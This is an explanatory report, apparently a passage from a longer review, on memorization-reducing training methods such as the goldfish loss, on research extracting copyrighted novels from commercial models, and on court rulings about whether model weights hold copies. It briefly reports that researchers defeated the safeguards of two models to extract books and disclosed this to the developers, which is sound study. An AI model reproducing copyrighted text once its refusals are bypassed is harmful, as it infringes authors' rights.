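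When training skips a quarter of the tokens, the model needs more text to learn as much. Hans and colleagues used 26.7 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 20 billion. Scores on standard tests were not consistently lower.

The method comes with no guarantee. An attacker who searched through many possible continuations recovered more text, especially when k was larger than 3. The researchers could also still tell whether a given text had been in the training data. With one technique, they correctly identified more than 60% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. This is a privacy weakness, but it could help an author prove that a developer used their book.

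With Memorization Sinks, the model learns from every token, but the developer needs an ID for every text and has to set aside neurons and later remove them. The goldfish loss requires neither step, but it discards some of the training signal. The two papers used different texts and measures, so their results don't show which method prevents more copying.

### Apertus, a released model trained with the goldfish loss

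Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used the goldfish loss to train Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a much lighter setting than Hans and colleagues favoured, skipping only 2% of tokens and choosing them based on the previous 50. At that rate, training skips about ten tokens in a 500-token passage, so protection depends on those tokens being hard to predict.

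To test memorization, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of books whose copyright has mostly expired, to the training data up to 128 times each. They then gave the models the start of each passage and measured ROUGE-L, the share of the original's words that reappeared in the same order. It stayed at about 0.18, the same as for passages the models had never seen. In this test the models always picked the most probable token, which often made their text repetitive and could have hidden memorization. The team therefore repeated the test on the larger model with random sampling, which produced more varied text, and the overlap was just as low.

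An earlier experiment shows how much of this is due to the goldfish loss. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most passages after seeing them 128 times, but scores stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss.

In October 2026, Xu, Turki and colleagues reported in *Apertus 1.5* that they had kept the same settings for the next version and extended the method to images and audio.

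The method's main weakness was with famous texts. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, the first Apertus models reproduced 22 with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.7, and all 22 were from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts, with slightly different line breaks and spacing. A single extra token changes the hash, so a word that the program skips in one copy counts towards the loss in another, and the model can learn the whole passage from the copies combined. These works are not under copyright, but a recent bestseller that fans have copied onto many websites could leak in the same way.

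## Books recovered from commercial models, and how courts treat text stored in weights

The Apertus team could plant known passages in the training data and check whether the models had memorized them. Companies that sell closed models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to judge memorization from what the models write. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tested the models as sold in August and September 2025, with safeguards in place, and recovered almost the entire text of two novels still under US copyright.

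### How the researchers measured recovery

A model that recites a long book usually makes small mistakes, such as a changed comma or a missing word. A test for exact copies would break the recitation into fragments, while a looser test might count chance similarities. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared each book with the model's output in four steps:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order.
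2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words in what is left, without counting the gaps.

The result is a score called near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

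Suppose a model's output matches an 80,000-word novel for 70 words, gets one word wrong, matches for 40 more, diverges for a page and then matches for another 60. The first two runs join into a passage of 110 words, which counts toward the score. The run of 60 is too far away to join them and too short to count alone. The score is 110 / 80,000, or about 0.14%.

The measure is strict because the researchers did not know what the models had trained on and had to infer it from the output. A near-exact match of 100 words is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Earlier work on commercial models accepted exact matches of about 38 words. The score also does not count passages that the model writes in the wrong order, so it probably understates how much text the models reproduced. It is not a legal test, though, and a model that recited a 40-word chorus perfectly would score zero.

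### The books and the results

Eleven of the thirteen books are under copyright in the United States, including *The Hobbit*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code* and *Catch-22*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. The researchers chose mostly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized heavily, so the results don't represent books in general. As a check, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered nothing from it.

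The researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue a book just by asking, but they first had to defeat the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the cost excludes the work of defeating the safeguards.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
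| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the companies. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly report the best single run. GPT-4.1 scored low, for example, because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. With more effort, the researchers recovered more text from it, so the model had memorized text that the refusal kept it from producing.

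The results also varied greatly between books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: the *Harry Potter* novel, *1984* and the two in the public domain. In most of the experiments on copyrighted books, the score was 10% or less, and the experiments extracted none of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, from any model. A low score for a long book can still represent a lot of text, as with Grok 3's 1.3% for *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

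Text that didn't count as copied often reused the books' characters, plots and themes. None of GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* counted as copied, but the model wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the same characters meeting the same enemy. The researchers read such passages only informally, and mention them because copyright can cover more than exact wording. Most of the filters and training methods described earlier don't address this kind of reuse.

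### What the companies did

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, but the paper records no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November, Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, though the researchers don't attribute this to their findings. When the 90 days ended, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

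Newer models have since replaced all four, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on the replacements. Their safeguards may be much better, but better refusals or filters would not show that the newer models had memorized less, as GPT-4.1's refusals illustrate. Whether this difference matters legally depends on what a court considers to be the copy.

### GEMA v. OpenAI: lyrics inside a model

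On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that a language model can itself contain an infringing copy. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken" among the songs and identifies the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

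GEMA's evidence was far simpler than the book experiment. Users could get a song's lyrics by giving its title and asking for the words or the chorus. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the answers because they write the prompts.

The court rejected both arguments, relying on technical research showing that training data can remain in a model's parameters. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*, the judges reasoned that fixing a work in mathematical form, including as numerical probability values, counts as reproducing it. They therefore treated the memorized lyrics as copies, even though nobody could open the model and read them.

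German law, following an EU directive, allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the court did not apply this exception because permanently memorizing the lyrics goes beyond analysing them. By this reasoning, developers who prevent their models from memorizing the lyrics they learn from would have a better claim to the exception.

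The judges also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, which draws on the court's press release, reports that they did so because the prompts were simple, and because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design and for what it memorized. The ruling doesn't settle who would be responsible for the text that Ahmed and colleagues got from Claude, because a user who defeats a model's safeguards to get a novel is in a different position from someone who asks for a song by name.

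GEMA won most of what it asked for, including an injunction and damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed a separate claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The alterations did not excuse the copying, because the original elements were still recognisable. Blocklists that change an occasional word would have the same problem, because the original text would remain recognisable.

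According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the injunction requires OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An output filter could satisfy the ban on reproduction, but it would leave the lyrics in the weights. To comply with the storage ban, OpenAI would need a model without the lyrics or, on a literal reading, servers in another country.

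OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Munich. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, and there appears to have been no decision by early December. Also on 31 July, the Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA in a similar case against Suno, whose AI generates music. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs at issue or training on them without permission. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, while *KI-Urteil* reports that the court has not finally decided the matter. The Suno ruling can also be appealed.

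The EU's highest court may settle some of these questions in C-250/25, a pending Hungarian case in which a news publisher is suing Google over its chatbot's answers. The Munich judges referred to it in the OpenAI case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, though the adviser's opinion doesn't bind the judges.

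### Getty Images v. Stability AI: a model that stores no photographs

A week before the Munich decision, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over the model. Getty's broadest claim was that Stability had infringed copyright by training on Getty's photographs. Getty withdrew this claim during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

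Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced. Stability had already blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, so winning would have achieved little more. A filter on prompts was enough to end the dispute over that claim, although no judge ruled that it was adequate.

Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and a copy made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Stability had offered the model's weights for download in the UK. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training them in Britain would have involved copying its photographs.

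Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that the law covers intangible articles, so a file of weights can in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that the file must actually be a copy of the work to count as one. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) describes her finding that training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights, but that they held only learned patterns and features and never the photographs' visual information.

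The reasoning is similar to how we might treat a painter who photocopies a hundred pictures without permission, studies the copies, burns them and paints something new. Making the photocopies may infringe copyright, but the painting does not become a copy just because the painter used them. The judge says it is not enough that the copying happened while the model was being made, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

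In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which Getty argues can cover an article that contains no actual copy. According to Tobitt, she thought this point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. No judgment appears to have been published yet.

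The appeal will not decide whether training on copyrighted work infringes British copyright, because Getty withdrew that claim. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid British copyright law by training their models abroad.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts asked whether the model contained the protected work, but the models were very different. The model in the Munich case could reproduce whole songs, and the court found that it contained the lyrics because simple questions were enough to make it output them. The London court was not persuaded that the model it considered held any of Getty's photographs, so it found that the model did not contain the protected work.

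A British judge might therefore decide differently about a language model that can write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Ahmed and colleagues argue that they could not have recovered the books unless the models had memorized them. A publisher with such evidence could argue that the weights contain a copy, without needing Getty's broader argument. The claim would still depend on someone bringing the weights into the UK. If a company runs the model on foreign servers and sends British users only its answers, the publisher might have to sue over the answers instead.

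It is still unclear how much of a work a model must store before it counts as a copy, and neither ruling gives a percentage that a developer could use as a target. A model that can recite only one famous sentence from a novel presumably isn't a copy of it, but the case is much stronger if the model can recite nearly the whole book.

### American courts and the value of a filter

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on what the copier does with the work and whether the result competes with it. An output filter can help a developer's fair use defense even if the weights contain copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books but still ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had not alleged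 that infringing text reached users, and he noted that Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public.

This ruling rested on the evidence before the court. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both *Bartz* and a similar case against Meta, the judges saw no compelling evidence that the models could produce substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books. The book experiment began about two months later. Its results might give future plaintiffs that evidence, but a defendant could answer that the researchers had to defeat Claude's safeguards and spent over $100 extracting a novel that costs far less to buy. That answer would be weaker for Gemini and Grok, whose safeguards the researchers did not have to defeat.

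In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the AI company Ross Intelligence, which found that copying protected material to build training data was not fair use (*US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Ross had used legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to build a competing legal search tool. The tool did not write new text, so courts may treat language models differently. If they don't, a filter would be no defence, because the developer would already have infringed by copying the material.

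### The lyrics guardrails and the EU code of practice

Some rights holders have negotiated controls on output without waiting for a ruling on training. In October 2023, Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics. The two sides settled part of the publishers' request for an early injunction, and a California judge approved the agreement in January 2025.

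Under the agreement, Anthropic keeps its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and applies them to new models. It may change how the guardrails work as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate and explain what it will do. This process resembles how software companies handle reports of security flaws, and it assumes that some lyrics will get past the guardrails.

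The agreement covers only those publishers' lyrics, so it did not protect the novels that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a few months later. It also left open whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics, and in March 2025 the judge refused to order an early halt to such training. The broader question remains unsettled. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers*, reported in November that all the US music industry's copyright cases against AI companies depend on fair use.

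The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and describes one way to meet obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its copyright chapter similarly commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, or to warn against them in the documentation if the model is open source, and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

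The code leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, so either an output filter or training against memorization could qualify. But the commitment applies whether the developer runs the model itself or supplies it to another company, so a filter attached only to the developer's own chat service probably wouldn't satisfy it for a model that other companies run. For open weights, where users can leave out any filter, preventing memorization is the safer choice. Signing the code doesn't protect a developer from copyright claims, so a company could follow it and still lose a case like GEMA's.

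### Matching the control to the legal claim

Each legal theory locates the infringement at a different stage, and a control helps only if it acts at that stage.

| Claim | Example | Control that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a copy | Both sides' dispute over lyrics in Claude | An output filter that catches exact and near copies |
| The weights contain a copy | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Training that prevents memorization, or deletion of the memorized text |
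| The developer used the work without permission | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*; Getty's withdrawn training claim | Leaving the work out, or removing its influence if permission ends |

An output filter is the most direct response to copyright claims about a model's answers, and a developer can add a new song to it within hours. Steering could also work if it reliably prevented copying, but a court would have little reason to prefer it just because it operates inside the model.

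Claims about text stored in the weights are harder to answer. Filters, refusal training and steering can all leave memorized text in the weights, as can unlearning methods that only hide it. Memorization Sinks comes closer to answering them because the developer deletes the weights meant to hold repeated text, and the goldfish loss is designed to keep the text from being stored. Both still leave some risk of memorization, especially for famous works with many slightly different copies. A developer relying on either would need to try to extract the text with all filters off, because a good filter could hide a failure from both the developer and the rights holder.

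If a rightsholder claims that the developer had no right to use a work, preventing memorization may not defeat the claim, because the model could still have benefited from training on the work. FlexOlmo's removable experts would let a developer withdraw a publisher's collection when a licence ends, provided that no other part of the model had trained on the same texts. But removing an expert affects only later use. If the original copying was unlawful, the developer could still owe damages, and the only technical measure that would have avoided the claim is leaving the work out of the training data.
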